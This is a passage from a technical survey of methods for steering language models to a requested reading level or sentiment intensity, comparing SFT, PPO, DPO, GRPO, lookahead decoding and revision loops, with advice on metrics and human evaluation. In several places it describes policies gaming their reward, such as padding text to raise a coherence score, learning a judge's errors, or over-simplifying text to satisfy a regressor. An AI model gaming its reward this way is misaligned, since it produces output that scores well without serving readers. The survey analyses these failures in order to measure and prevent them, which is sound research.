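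Parkar and colleagues split the measures in their evaluation of RLDE into two tiers to avoid circularity. The first tier contains the measures also used in the reward: FRE, perplexity, a grammar score and similarity to the original text. They treat these as checks that training worked, and base their claims about editing quality on the second tier, which they kept out of the reward.

The second tier includes three measures of similarity to human revisions (SARI, GLEU and BERTScore), the comparison with human corrections, measures of coherence, and ratings by three experts. Parkar and colleagues left coherence out of the reward because they measured it by the similarity of neighbouring sentences, which a policy could raise by repeating words or adding phrases such as "furthermore".

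On this tier, RLDE's overall quality rating was 4.4 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the unedited drafts and 4.6 for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. RLDE preserved meaning better than GPT-4, with a rating of 4.9 against 4.5.

But the experts did not rate how easy the edited text was to read, although FRE had the largest weight in the reward. They rated grammar, fluency, meaning, coherence and overall quality, and counted unnecessary edits. SARI is a poor substitute for a readability rating, since Nakamachi and colleagues found that it could hardly identify the simpler of two versions of a sentence. The coherence measures are also only partly independent of the reward, because they use the same embedding model as its penalty for lost meaning. RLDE is a good example of how to organise a test, but it provides no evidence about hitting a requested level, because it only pushes readability upward.

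### Measuring whether texts hit their targets

Suppose a held-out judge gives text i a score s(i), and the prompt requested the level t(i). The mean absolute error (MAE) per text is:

MAE = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |s(i) − t(i)|

The sum runs over all n texts. Exact accuracy is the share of texts that the judge places at the requested level, and adjacent accuracy is the share it places there or one level away. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores for a single target.

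Many papers instead average the scores for each target and report how far that average is from the target. The following table uses four hypothetical policies with a three-star target to show why this is misleading.

| Judge's ratings | Error of the average | MAE per text | Exact accuracy | Adjacent accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half one star, half five | 0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
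| All four stars | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 20% two, 60% three, 20% four | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 100% | 0.63 |
| 10% one, 80% three, 10% five | 0 | 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 0.89 |

The policy that splits its output evenly between one-star and five-star reviews averages exactly three stars without ever writing a three-star review, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The mean squared error per text equals the squared error of the average plus the variance, so the error of the average does not reflect how widely the ratings are spread.

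In the summarisation results for a target FRE of 50, PPO moved the average score further from the target but slightly reduced the error of individual summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 48.4, which is 1.6 points off the target, while the average after PPO was 53.5, which is 3.5 points off. Individual summaries missed the target by an average of 9.5 points before PPO and 9.2 points after.

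MAE can also hide differences between policies. The policies in the last two rows of the table both have an MAE of 0.4, but one makes small errors often and the other makes large errors occasionally. Adjacent accuracy distinguishes them, but a high score is too easy to get on short scales. With three levels, a policy that always writes at the middle level has an adjacent accuracy of 100%.

A paper needs to report rank correlation as well as MAE, because rank correlation tests whether the policy responds to the request at all. Spearman's version ranks the texts by requested level and by the judge's score, then correlates the ranks. If the targets are FRE scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the texts score 48, 52, 56 and 60, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the MAE is 16 points. A policy whose texts score about 60 whatever the target has an MAE of about 20, only slightly worse, but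 a rank correlation near 0.

Averaging over levels can hide a failure at one of them. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, the best prompt had an overall similarity of 0.91 to the reference profiles, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the predicted reading levels matched the reference levels with a similarity of 0.99. At B1, however, the profile similarity was −0.23, because the essays drifted towards B2. The researchers also averaged all the essays at each level before comparing them, so even the results for individual levels don't show how much the essays varied. A table of requested levels against judged levels, with the number of texts in each cell, would show both the drift and the spread.

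### The floor under the error

Even texts exactly at the requested level would not get perfect scores, because the judge makes errors. Researchers can measure these errors by running the judge on human-written texts whose levels are known. Similarly, Yanamoto and colleagues compared the estimated grades of their generated sentences with those of human references.

Their judge had a typical error of about 1.8 grades on human-written sentences. If its errors are independent of the policy's, a policy with a typical true miss of m grades has a measured miss of √(m² + 1.8²). A true miss of 2 grades is then measured as 2.7, a miss of 1 as 2.1, and a miss of 0 as 1.8. Reducing the true miss from 1 grade to 0 therefore lowers the measured miss by only 0.3.

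A measured error below 1.8 would mean that the judge's predicted grades are closer to the target grades for generated sentences than for professional editors' sentences. This could happen if the policy writes in an unusually uniform way or has learned the judge's errors, neither of which makes its text better suited to the grade. The true floor is probably somewhat lower than 1.8 because Newsela's sentence grades are noisy. The floor also differs between levels, so a paper should report the judge's error on reference sentences for each level.

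### How well automatic judges agree with readers

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared scores from formulas and from prompted language models with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested similar measures on five English datasets with human labels for difficulty. The second paper used Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two measures order 70% of pairs the same way. Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so the two columns below aren't comparable. Both columns ignore the sign for measures where a high score means easy text.

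| Measure | Correlation, 60 summaries | Kendall's tau, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Dale–Chall, a formula with a list of familiar words | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| README++, a CEFR classifier | – | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Meta Rater, trained to rate readability | – | 0.17 at most |
| Meta Rater, trained to rate professionalism | – | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Prompted language models | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.73 |

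The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the formula Cachola and colleagues found most often in papers on plain-language summaries, had a correlation of only 0.16. In one of their examples, readers rated a summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most formulas put it at college level or above. The formulas count the long words in "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but don't account for the summary's explanation that this is a very serious lung disease.

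Formulas also can't measure much of what readers notice. Belem and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their ratings of 90 explanations, and wording was the most common. But people also often called a text high-school or graduate level because of where its topic appears in the curriculum, or called it elementary because it used examples and analogies.

Agreement is worse for single sentences. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, tested eight formulas and 1,066 other text features on 600 simplified sentences, each rated for simplicity by 15 people. The strongest correlation with those ratings was 0.20. Comparing each simplification with its original raised it only to 0.22. Both figures overstate the agreement, because each is the highest of more than a thousand correlations. No formula was among the ten strongest measures of simplicity.

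The two versions of Meta Rater show that a classifier's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The professionalism version tracked difficulty fairly well, but the readability version hardly did. Belem and colleagues suspect that the readability version put nearly every text in the same class because all the texts were clear and grammatical.

Prompted language models are the best automatic option here, with some reservations. Cachola and colleagues chose the best of three prompts using the same 60 summaries on which they evaluated it, so their figures may be slightly high. When Belem and colleagues asked a model to rate school science texts from 0 to 100, 81% of its scores were one of three values. A model that scores this way may rank texts well overall but fail to separate neighbouring levels.

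These studies cover difficulty but not sentiment. Star classifiers have plenty of labelled reviews to learn from, but the stars record what the writer thought of the restaurant, and readers might not infer the same rating from the text. Testing this requires showing readers the review without its stars and asking them to guess the rating.

### Asking people

The studies in the next table used three different protocols.

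| | Best-and-worst choice | Matching a reference | Expert grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Ribeiro and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Parkar and colleagues |
| Raters | 22 crowdworkers | Three linguistics graduate students | Three language specialists |
| Sample | 1,000 sets of three summaries | 30 sentences per level | 200 paragraphs in four versions |
| Agreement | None given | None given | Kappa 0.82, alpha 0.81 |
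| Question about level | Which is easiest, and which is hardest? | Does it match this example? | None |

In the best-and-worst protocol, two workers picked the most and least readable summary from each set of three. Ribeiro and colleagues treated each set as a game that the easiest summary won and the hardest lost, and calculated ratings much as chess federations do. People find such choices easy, and the method needs no experts. But the ratings are only relative, so they can't be used to tell whether a summary suits an 11-year-old. They can be used to tell when readers don't notice a difference. For example, the PPO model's summaries with FRE targets of 70, 50 and 30 had readability ratings of 31.1, 29.5 and 30.0, and these differ by less than the uncertainty of about 2.2 in each rating.

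A matching task comes closer to testing the level itself. Li and colleagues gave the raters a sentence of known CEFR level and asked whether the policy's simplification was equally simple, which takes less expertise than assigning a level. The share of matches was 83% for level A, 63% for B and 60% for C. With 30 sentences per level, the 95% confidence interval around 63% runs from about 45% to 78%, so the sample is too small to distinguish B from C.

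Li and colleagues also asked the raters to choose between sentences written for different levels, including human-written references. The raters preferred the reference for the right level to a sentence for another level 87% of the time. This is a realistic ceiling for the policy on this test, just as the judge's error on references is a floor for the policy's error in automatic scoring.

Experts who know the scale can assign each text an absolute level. Parkar and colleagues had experts grade other qualities, but the procedure would transfer well. Each five-point scale had written definitions for its lowest, middle and highest points, the order of the texts varied, and the experts didn't know which system had produced which text. Ratings of the same paragraph aren't independent, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole paragraphs with all their versions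 and ratings.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C)

P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. If raters agree on 80% of texts and chance would produce 40%, κ is 0.67. This version of κ treats a one-level disagreement the same as a four-level one. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger disagreements more weight, which suits graded attributes better. Either figure can be high because some comparisons are easy. The unedited drafts averaged 2.1 for grammar and GPT-4's versions averaged 4.7, so agreement across all the texts is weak evidence that the experts could reliably tell a 4.4 from a 4.6.

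To test for a requested level, a sensible design combines the last two protocols. Researchers mix human-written references of known level with about 100 generated texts per target, and three raters who know the scale assign each text a level without seeing the target. Accuracy measured on 100 texts has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. If the texts are for children or language learners, researchers should also have some of these readers read them and answer comprehension questions, because they may not understand a text that an expert considers easy.

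### A checklist for reading a paper's claim

1. **Which judge supplied the reward?** If the headline result comes from the same judge, or from one trained on the same labels, it shows only that optimisation worked.
2. **Is the error per text?** A small error in the average score is compatible with every text missing its target.
3. **How did the worst level do?** Look for separate figures for each target, especially the easiest and hardest.
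4. **Did the policy respond to the request?** The judge's scores should rise with the requested level, and their range should be close to the range of the targets.
5. **How does the judge score human-written references?** Be suspicious of gains that take the policy below that error.
6. **What happened to meaning and fluency?** The figures should come from the same texts and from measures outside the reward.
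7. **What are the baselines?** PPO should beat the SFT model and a current language model with a good prompt. The unedited source shows how much credit copying would earn.
8. **What did people rate?** High marks for fluency or overall quality don't establish that a text is at the requested level.
9. **How many texts and raters were there at each level?** With 30 texts, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. Agreement figures should come from ratings made before the raters discussed them.
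10. **How many training runs were there?** One run can't show whether a small gain would survive a different random seed. Parkar and colleagues averaged five.

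## Results for readability and language level

Three studies used SFT to teach a model to write at a requested reading level and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. In all three, the second stage brought texts closer to the target level on average, as measured by the scorer that supplied the reward. Most gains were modest, and some methods that require less compute came closer to the target.

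### What reinforcement learning adds to SFT

In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large to summarise news articles at a requested Flesch Reading Ease (FRE) score, then ran PPO. They tested targets of 90, 70, 50 and 30 on articles that were fairly hard to read, with scores below 50. Yanamoto and colleagues trained a smaller model on 394,300 pairs of Newsela sentences, with a marker at the start of each source sentence giving the target grade. They then trained it further with REINFORCE instead of PPO.

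Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, had models write short stories from a plot summary at any of the six CEFR levels. They scored the level of each story with a linear regression on word frequency, sentence structure and parts of speech. The regression was trained on about 2,700 texts and explained 80% of the variation in level on held-out texts. They left text length out of the features so that the model couldn't reach a target level during PPO just by writing more or less. For SFT, they used 2,000 stories that GPT-4 wrote at requested levels. The PPO reward was the negative squared difference between the regression's score and the target level.

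The table gives the average error for summaries and sentences. For stories, it gives the root-mean-square error, because Malik and colleagues report squared errors.

| Task and policy | Unit | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, Flan-T5-large | FRE points | 15.1 | 11.8 | 22% |
| Newsela sentences, small Transformer | School grades | 1.15 | 0.98 | 15% |
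| Stories, Llama 2 7B | CEFR levels | 0.90 | 0.62 | 31% |
| Stories, Mistral 7B | CEFR levels | 0.83 | 0.77 | 7% |

Mistral's gain could easily be due to chance, since its squared error fell from 0.69 to 0.60 and each figure has a standard error of 0.05. PPO clearly helped Llama, but SFT had done more. The best prompt for the untrained chat version of Llama gave a squared error of 1.53. SFT reduced this to 0.81, and PPO then reduced it to 0.39.

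Malik and colleagues observed that their fine-tuned models already responded to the requested level, but that the models' levels didn't match the judge's. Much of what Llama learned from PPO may therefore have been this judge's version of the CEFR scale. That is useful only if the judge is right, and CEFR labels vary. When the researchers trained a judge on one CEFR dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped. PPO was also unstable, and training for too long led to repeated phrases or strings of meaningless characters.

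### Better control or just easier text

Separate results for each target give a less flattering picture of the summaries.

| Target FRE | Average score, SFT | Average score, PPO | Average miss, SFT | Average miss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (age 11) | 67.6 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| 70 (middle school) | 57.7 | 64.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| 50 (high school) | 48.4 | 53.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 30 (college) | 41.1 | 43.8 | 14.7 | 15.6 |

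PPO made the summaries easier at every target, including the college target, where they were already too easy. The policy also became more responsive to the requested level, as the range of average scores widened from 26.5 points to 34, but this is still short of the 60 points that the targets span.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the average judged grade of the Newsela sentences at all seven targets. The gap between the averages for grades 2 and 8 hardly changed (3.90 grades before and 3.93 after), so the improvement came mostly from a general shift towards easier sentences. At grade 8, where SFT sentences were already slightly too easy, the error grew from 1.47 grades to 1.54.

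A likely reason is that the SFT texts were too hard at most targets (three of four for the summaries and six of seven for the sentences). Most updates therefore favored easier writing, and because all levels share the policy's weights, this change spread to the one level where the texts needed to be harder. Drawing more prompts for that level, or training it separately, might prevent this.

Yanamoto and colleagues also ran their judge on the professional editors' sentences, which were off from their labelled grades by 1.01 on average, slightly more than the trained model's 0.98. This error is smaller than the 1.8 grades given earlier partly because it averages absolute errors instead of squared ones. The model had a smaller error than the editors only at grades 2, 3 and 4. At grade 8, the editors' error was 0.92 and the model's was 1.54. Because this judge also supplied the reward, the model's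 lower overall error is not evidence that it writes for a grade better than professionals do.

Their human evaluation was inconclusive. Crowdworkers ranked outputs and references for 100 sentences by simplicity, and the researchers averaged the differences in rank. The trained model's average difference was −0.013, close to the ideal of zero, compared with 0.087 for SFT. But sentences that are too easy cancel out sentences that are too hard in this average. A model given no target grade scored 0.046, closer to zero than the SFT model, which was given one.

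### What readers noticed

Crowdworkers also rated the news summaries, and their ratings conflict with the FRE results for PPO. Every system started with a rating of 25. The lowest rating, 7.9, has an uncertainty of about 3.5, and the others have uncertainties between 2 and 2.5.

| Target FRE | Ease of reading, SFT | Ease of reading, PPO | Informativeness, SFT | Informativeness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
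| 90 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 23.3 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 21.8 |
| 50 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 25.4 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 |

At the easiest target, PPO raised the average FRE by 10 points, but readers found the summaries hardly any easier and much less informative. Readers found the summaries for the other targets easier, which is the wrong direction for the college level. Their ease ratings for the four targets spanned 10.6 points after SFT but only 5.2 after PPO, even though PPO had separated the levels more clearly by FRE.

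Other measures also got worse at the easiest target. Overlap with the human-written summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 35.4 to 28.6. The share of summaries that a factuality classifier judged consistent with the article fell from 63% to 58%. Most of the other methods kept summaries close to the length of the human-written ones, but PPO did not, and nothing in its reward encouraged it to.

The Newsela model lost meaning too. Crowdworkers gave it 2.08 out of 4 for preserving the source's meaning, compared with 2.32 for the SFT model, while grammar stayed about the same. It reduced a sentence about fossil fuels, greenhouse gases and climate change to "The burning of oil and gas makes the Earth warm." Yanamoto and colleagues point out that professional editors also cut heavily, and that 44% of the reference sentences drop more than half of the source's words. But the SFT model learned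 from the same references and kept more of the meaning, so the editors' cuts don't fully explain the loss.

Llama's stories lost less quality, with GPT-4 rating their fluency 9.2 out of 10, down from 9.3, and their consistency with the plot 9.6, down from 9.8. The model can invent the details when given a short plot summary, so it can write simply without leaving much out. Thirteen volunteers, who were peers and colleagues of the researchers, rated the trained model's language 4.3 out of 5 and the language in GPT-4's stories 4.6.

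The volunteers also read pairs of the trained model's stories and picked the harder one. The further apart the judge's scores for two stories were, the more often the volunteers' choice matched the judge's. This is better evidence than a test on human-written text, because it checks the judge on the trained model's own output. The result supports the order of the levels, but the volunteers weren't asked whether a story was at A2 or B1.

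### Steering or selecting text during generation

The lookahead method in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* measures readability while the model writes, instead of training the model to hit a score. At every step, it takes the likely next tokens, extends the summary by up to 20 more tokens for each, computes the FRE of each extended version, and favors the candidates that lead towards the target. The model needs only SFT.

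Lookahead missed the target by 4.5 points on average, compared with 11.8 for PPO. At the college level, where the target was 30, its summaries averaged 31.9. The improvement also held for readability formulas that the method didn't use. The absolute correlation between the requested level and the Gunning fog index was 0.67 with lookahead and 0.42 with PPO. A PPO policy has to learn which patterns usually produce a given score, whereas lookahead can correct each summary during generation.

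But lookahead optimises FRE even more directly than PPO does, and readers again perceived less improvement than FRE measured. At a target of 90, lookahead summaries scored 15.6 FRE points higher than SFT summaries, yet readers rated them slightly harder to read (30.4 against 33.4). The factuality classifier accepted only 54% of the lookahead summaries, and an automatic coherence score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The method is also slow because it generates and discards many continuations. Looking only three tokens ahead raised the average miss to 6.1 points on the validation set, still well below PPO's.

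Li and colleagues compared PPO with FUDGE, a lighter steering method, and with a T5 model trained on sentence pairs with a level marker. FUDGE uses a classifier to estimate, from the unfinished text, how likely it is that the finished text will be at the target level, and adjusts the next-token probabilities accordingly. The three students from the matching test described earlier rated the outputs of all three systems and judged whether each output kept the source's meaning.

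| Method | Level match, A | Level match, B | Level match, C | Meaning kept, range over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with level markers | 10% | 17% | 17% | 13–16% |
| FUDGE | 43% | 47% | 33% | 43–50% |
| PPO | 83% | 63% | 60% | 76–83% |

With 30 sentences per level, PPO and FUDGE differ by only five sentences at level B, which could be due to chance. Over all 90 sentences the difference is clear, with PPO matching the requested level 69% of the time and FUDGE 41%. This is the best evidence from human evaluation that PPO can produce text at a requested reading level.

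The student ratings are weaker evidence that PPO caused the improvement, because the students didn't rate sentences from Phi-3-mini before PPO. A good prompt for the same model might have matched the target level as often. The T5 results are little evidence of what SFT could achieve, because T5 so rarely kept the meaning. The reward gave the policy points for each word from the C-level list, and the vocabulary counts suggest that it somewhat overshot at level C. Those words made up 4% of the text before training and 19% after it, compared with 8% of human-written C-level sentences.

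The simplest alternative is to generate several drafts and keep the one the judge places closest to the target. Using three drafts per story reduced the squared error of Malik and colleagues' PPO-trained Llama from 0.39 to 0.15, but took three times as much generation. Selection also depends on having a draft near the target. Ribeiro and colleagues sampled several summaries from GPT-3.5 for each request, but when the target readability score was 90, the closest summaries averaged only 50.9.

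Selecting from a few drafts also optimizes less strongly against the judge than a long PPO run does. Keeping the best of n drafts changes the distribution of texts by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n nats, or 0.43 nats for three drafts. PPO runs often reach several nats or more. Three drafts are therefore unlikely to include a text that the starting model would almost never write.

### Training on good and bad candidates

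With direct preference optimization (DPO), the judge's only task is to pick a good and a bad candidate for each prompt before training starts. Training then minimizes this loss:

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(g) ÷ π_ref(g)) − ln(π(b) ÷ π_ref(b))])

Here g is the good text, b is the bad one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the complete text. The formula follows from the earlier equation for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives R(y) = β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z. Two texts for the same prompt share the same Z, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The expression in the loss is therefore the difference in reward that the current policy implies, and training increases it.

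With β = 0.1, the DPO loss starts at 0.69 because the policy and the reference model are identical. If the good text becomes four times as probable and the bad text a quarter as probable, the loss falls to 0.56. DPO needs no value network and generates no new texts during training, but it can't correct faults that appear only once the policy has changed.

Mustakova and Sorokin tested DPO on YandexGPT-5-Lite, an eight-billion-parameter model. The model simplified 752 short, difficult Russian texts to levels A1, A2 and B1. The table gives the share that their regressor placed at the requested level, for texts from science articles and from learner material.

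| Training | Science | Learner material |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 44% | 60% |
| SFT on the best candidates, from both kinds of text | 61% | 69% |
| DPO, candidates closest to and farthest from the middle of the level | 43% | 60% |
| DPO, A1 and B1 pairs pushing in one direction | 52% | 76% |
| DPO, B1 pairs with both kinds of error | 66% | 79% |
| DPO, the same with added science pairs | 92% | 82% |

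The choice of preference pairs had a large effect on accuracy. With one-directional pairs, the preferred B1 example was always the most complex candidate and the rejected one was always the simplest. DPO therefore taught the model to make B1 texts as complex as it could, and accuracy on B1 science texts fell from 74% to 10%. Adding rejected examples that were too complex raised accuracy to 59%.

Mustakova and Sorokin attribute the failure of the first DPO version to pairs that ignored whether the bad text was too easy or too hard, but that can't be the whole explanation. At A1, the bad text was the harder one in 99% of those pairs, almost the same as in the next version, yet only 9% of science texts reached A1, compared with 73% with that version. All of the first version's results are within four percentage points of the untrained model's, so the training may have had little effect.

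Across both sets of texts, the best version reached the requested level 87% of the time, as measured by the same regressor that had picked the training pairs. A single human annotator checked the grammar, but not the vocabulary, of 60 texts and placed 45 (75%) at the requested level. With so few texts, the true share could be between about 63% and 84%.

The regressor's scores and the human ratings differed most at A1. The regressor scored every A1 text as being at the right level, but three native speakers gave these texts between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for keeping the content, while A2 and B1 texts scored above 4.2 on both. Sentences at A1 averaged 3.5 words. One source text explained that urban land was expensive, so developers built apartment houses close together, and its A1 version began "The city is expensive."

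This failure follows from how the researchers chose the A1 pairs. The good example was always the simplest candidate, so training rewarded simplicity without limit. Even at A1, the lowest level, a text can be too bare to be useful, but the regressor could not penalize this.

### How close prompting gets

Prompting is a baseline that needs no training, and its results vary widely between models. Malik and colleagues asked GPT-4 for stories at each CEFR level and got a squared error of 0.57. When they added descriptions of all six levels and an example text at the target level, the error fell to 0.28. The same prompts helped Llama and Mistral far less. GPT-4's error of 0.28 was also lower than the PPO-trained Llama's 0.39, although GPT-4 had no training on the judge's scores. The longer prompt used 935 tokens instead of 132, and GPT-4 costs more per token, so the trained Llama was still much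 cheaper to run.

Qiu and colleagues asked 25 models to answer patients' questions at a grade 6 reading level. On questions asking for advice, the average Flesch–Kincaid grade ranged from 2.8 for Qwen2.5 32B to 9.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked four open models for answers at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The answers got harder to read as the requested grade rose, but they stayed below the targets, and the gap was widest at the highest grades.

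Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, found nearly the opposite. They had GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash write passages at five levels, each defined as a range of school grades, and measured each passage's grade by averaging four readability formulas. The passages were about two to three grades too easy at the two lowest levels, about six grades too hard at the middle level, and 8.6 to 11.6 grades too hard at the two highest. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested range.

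Zhou and colleagues conclude that the error is systematic and therefore correctable. The error was similar for their three models. But at high grades, the error in the health answers was in the opposite direction, so a correction developed for one task and prompt probably won't transfer to another. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may follow such requests better.

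More specific prompts help models match a requested level. For Arabic essays, *Can LLMs Control Readability?* used a GPT model to suggest words for each topic and level, kept only those that a graded dictionary placed at that level, and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o's essays then matched the requested levels much more closely on average, although the B1 essays still tended towards B2.

Prompting alone may not make a model's replies simple enough for beginners. It failed to do so in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested conversation practice with university students of Japanese. Methods that control generation more directly raised comprehensibility from 39.4% to 83.3%. Most studies in this field never test their texts on the intended readers.

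Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of prompting and reinforcement learning on the same model, though they used GRPO instead of PPO. For Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO brought the average grade closer to 6 than prompting did for every type of question. On advice questions, the average grade rose from 3.6 to 5.7. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test described earlier rose from 69.8% to 76.7% for advice questions, from 69.2% to 73.4% for factual questions, and from 79.7% to 83.3% for questions about reasons.

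As with the word-level rewards, Llama 3.1 had less room to improve, because a prompt had already brought its answers close to grade 6, and its accuracy often fell.

### Measuring and revising without training

Zhou and colleagues also built a program that computes each passage's average grade from the four formulas. If the average is outside the requested range, the program has the model replace words, restructure sentences or do both. The program accepts an edit that moves the average closer to the middle of the range and keeps enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords. It repeats this process up to five times.

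In 240 runs with three models, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages ended in the requested range, after an average of fewer than two rounds of edits. GPT-5 mini improved from 31.6% with a single prompt to 92.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast improved from 21.1% to 98.8%.

These figures exaggerate the benefit somewhat. The single prompts produced new passages, while the revision runs started from existing ones, some of which may already have been close to the target. The program also stops as soon as a passage is in range according to the formulas, and success is measured with the same formulas. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a tautology as a claim about real difficulty. Nobody checked whether readers found the passages easier or harder.

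The content check also detects only missing items, so a passage that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass. An entailment classifier could be added to catch this without training the language model.

Each accepted passage took between 8,754 tokens (DeepSeek V3.2) and 19,605 tokens (GPT-5 mini), counting prompts and output. A trained policy could write a 450-word passage with about 700 tokens, including the prompt.

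### When reinforcement learning is worth the cost

That difference in tokens gives a rough idea of how many passages a project must produce before training saves computation overall. Suppose a PPO run uses 200 batches of 512 texts, each 600 tokens long, for a total of 61 million tokens. Training on a text might take 20 times as much computation as generating it, because PPO also runs the reference model and updates two networks several times. The run then takes as much computation as generating 1.2 billion tokens. If the trained policy and the revising model are the same size, training saves computation after roughly 65,000 to 150,000 passages. If the policy needs a tenth as much computation per token, the range falls to about 6,000 to 14,000.

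These estimates leave out failed runs and the human ratings needed to check the judge, either of which can cost more than the computation. A teacher who needs a few hundred texts is therefore better off with a prompt and a revision program. A language-learning app that generates thousands of texts a day could quickly recover the cost of training.

The case for reinforcement learning also depends on how long the judge takes to run. It is weak for a readability formula, which is fast enough for a program to check every text during use. It is stronger for a large judge model, which would slow down every reply but is no longer needed once the policy is trained. Training also suits systems that must run on a small model, and systems that show text to the user as it is being written and so cannot compare finished drafts.

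A new project can sensibly start with a prompt that describes the levels and gives an example, then add a choice among three drafts. If it needs a smaller or faster model, the accepted drafts can be used for SFT, and pairs of accepted and rejected drafts for DPO. PPO or GRPO is worth trying if the outputs still consistently miss the target level when scored by a held-out judge. No study here compared DPO with PPO on the same task, so the reason to try DPO first is that it takes less compute. The methods also combine well, since Malik and colleagues got their lowest error by running PPO and then choosing among three drafts.

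## Results for sentiment intensity

Most experiments with sentiment rewards train a model only to make its text as positive as the KL penalty allows. They help in choosing a judge and an algorithm, but a model that does well in them may still be unable to write a four-star review instead of a five-star one. Gu and colleagues tested this ability in January 2026, and two studies later that year used continuous scales of emotion.

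### Positive text without a target level

An accurate classifier can still reward the wrong kind of positivity. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons with one trained on rewards from a classifier of Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the first policy's continuations for 77% of 1,024 book passages. The classifier accurately distinguished reviews by happy customers from reviews by unhappy ones, but the labellers were looking for a "positive and happy" continuation of a story.

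The 77% partly reflects who did the judging, because labellers from the same service had supplied the comparisons that trained the winning policy. The labellers also interpreted the task differently from the researchers, agreeing with them only 38% of the time on which of four continuations was best for sentiment. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 25%.

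OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a coding error from the same project that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but training favored whatever labellers rated lowest. They had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

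*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used film reviews to measure how much PPO adds to SFT. A GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters continued each review as positively as possible, and a DistilBERT classifier supplied the reward. The sentiment score in the table comes from a classifier trained on all the labelled reviews.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
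|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| SFT | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| PPO, classifier trained on 10% of the data | 0.598 | 35.9 |
| PPO without a discount | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Crowdworkers also rated PPO higher than SFT on this task. Training the classifier on a tenth of the labelled data lowered the policy's score by only 0.004. PPO with a learned reward beat a supervised model trained on five times as much data. Labelling a review as positive or negative is also easier than writing one.

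The researchers' usual discount of 0.95 leaves only 13% of the final reward after 40 tokens, so removing it lets the policy drift further with the same KL weight. The result without a discount therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier advice to set γ to 1. A fair comparison would raise the KL weight until both versions had the same KL divergence.

### PPO and DPO on film reviews

None of the readability studies compared PPO with DPO on the same task, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, compared them on generating positive film reviews. Both methods started from GPT-2 large fine-tuned on reviews. A sentiment classifier scored pairs of continuations, and the more positive one in each pair counted as preferred. DPO trained on these pairs, while PPO used either a reward model learned from them or the classifier's score.

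A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference model, so the researchers compared rewards at equal KL divergence. They ran 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and tested each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence, beating even PPO runs with direct access to the classifier's score.

DPO's advantage over PPO is surprising because both methods have the same ideal policy, and the PPO runs with the classifier's score had better information. The gap must therefore come from the optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues found that after two million continuations, PPO was well short of the best possible reward for its KL divergence, and that longer training removed most of this shortfall. In the DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained until convergence and tuned one of their PPO versions, so short training may not explain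 their result, but other PPO settings might have done better.

Researchers still use this test. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same classifier and reports a better trade-off than DPO's. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the same set-up to study which comparisons are worth collecting. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) has a similar film-review task with a positive or negative target. Its reward adds the share of distinct words to the classifier's probability, which discourages repetition.

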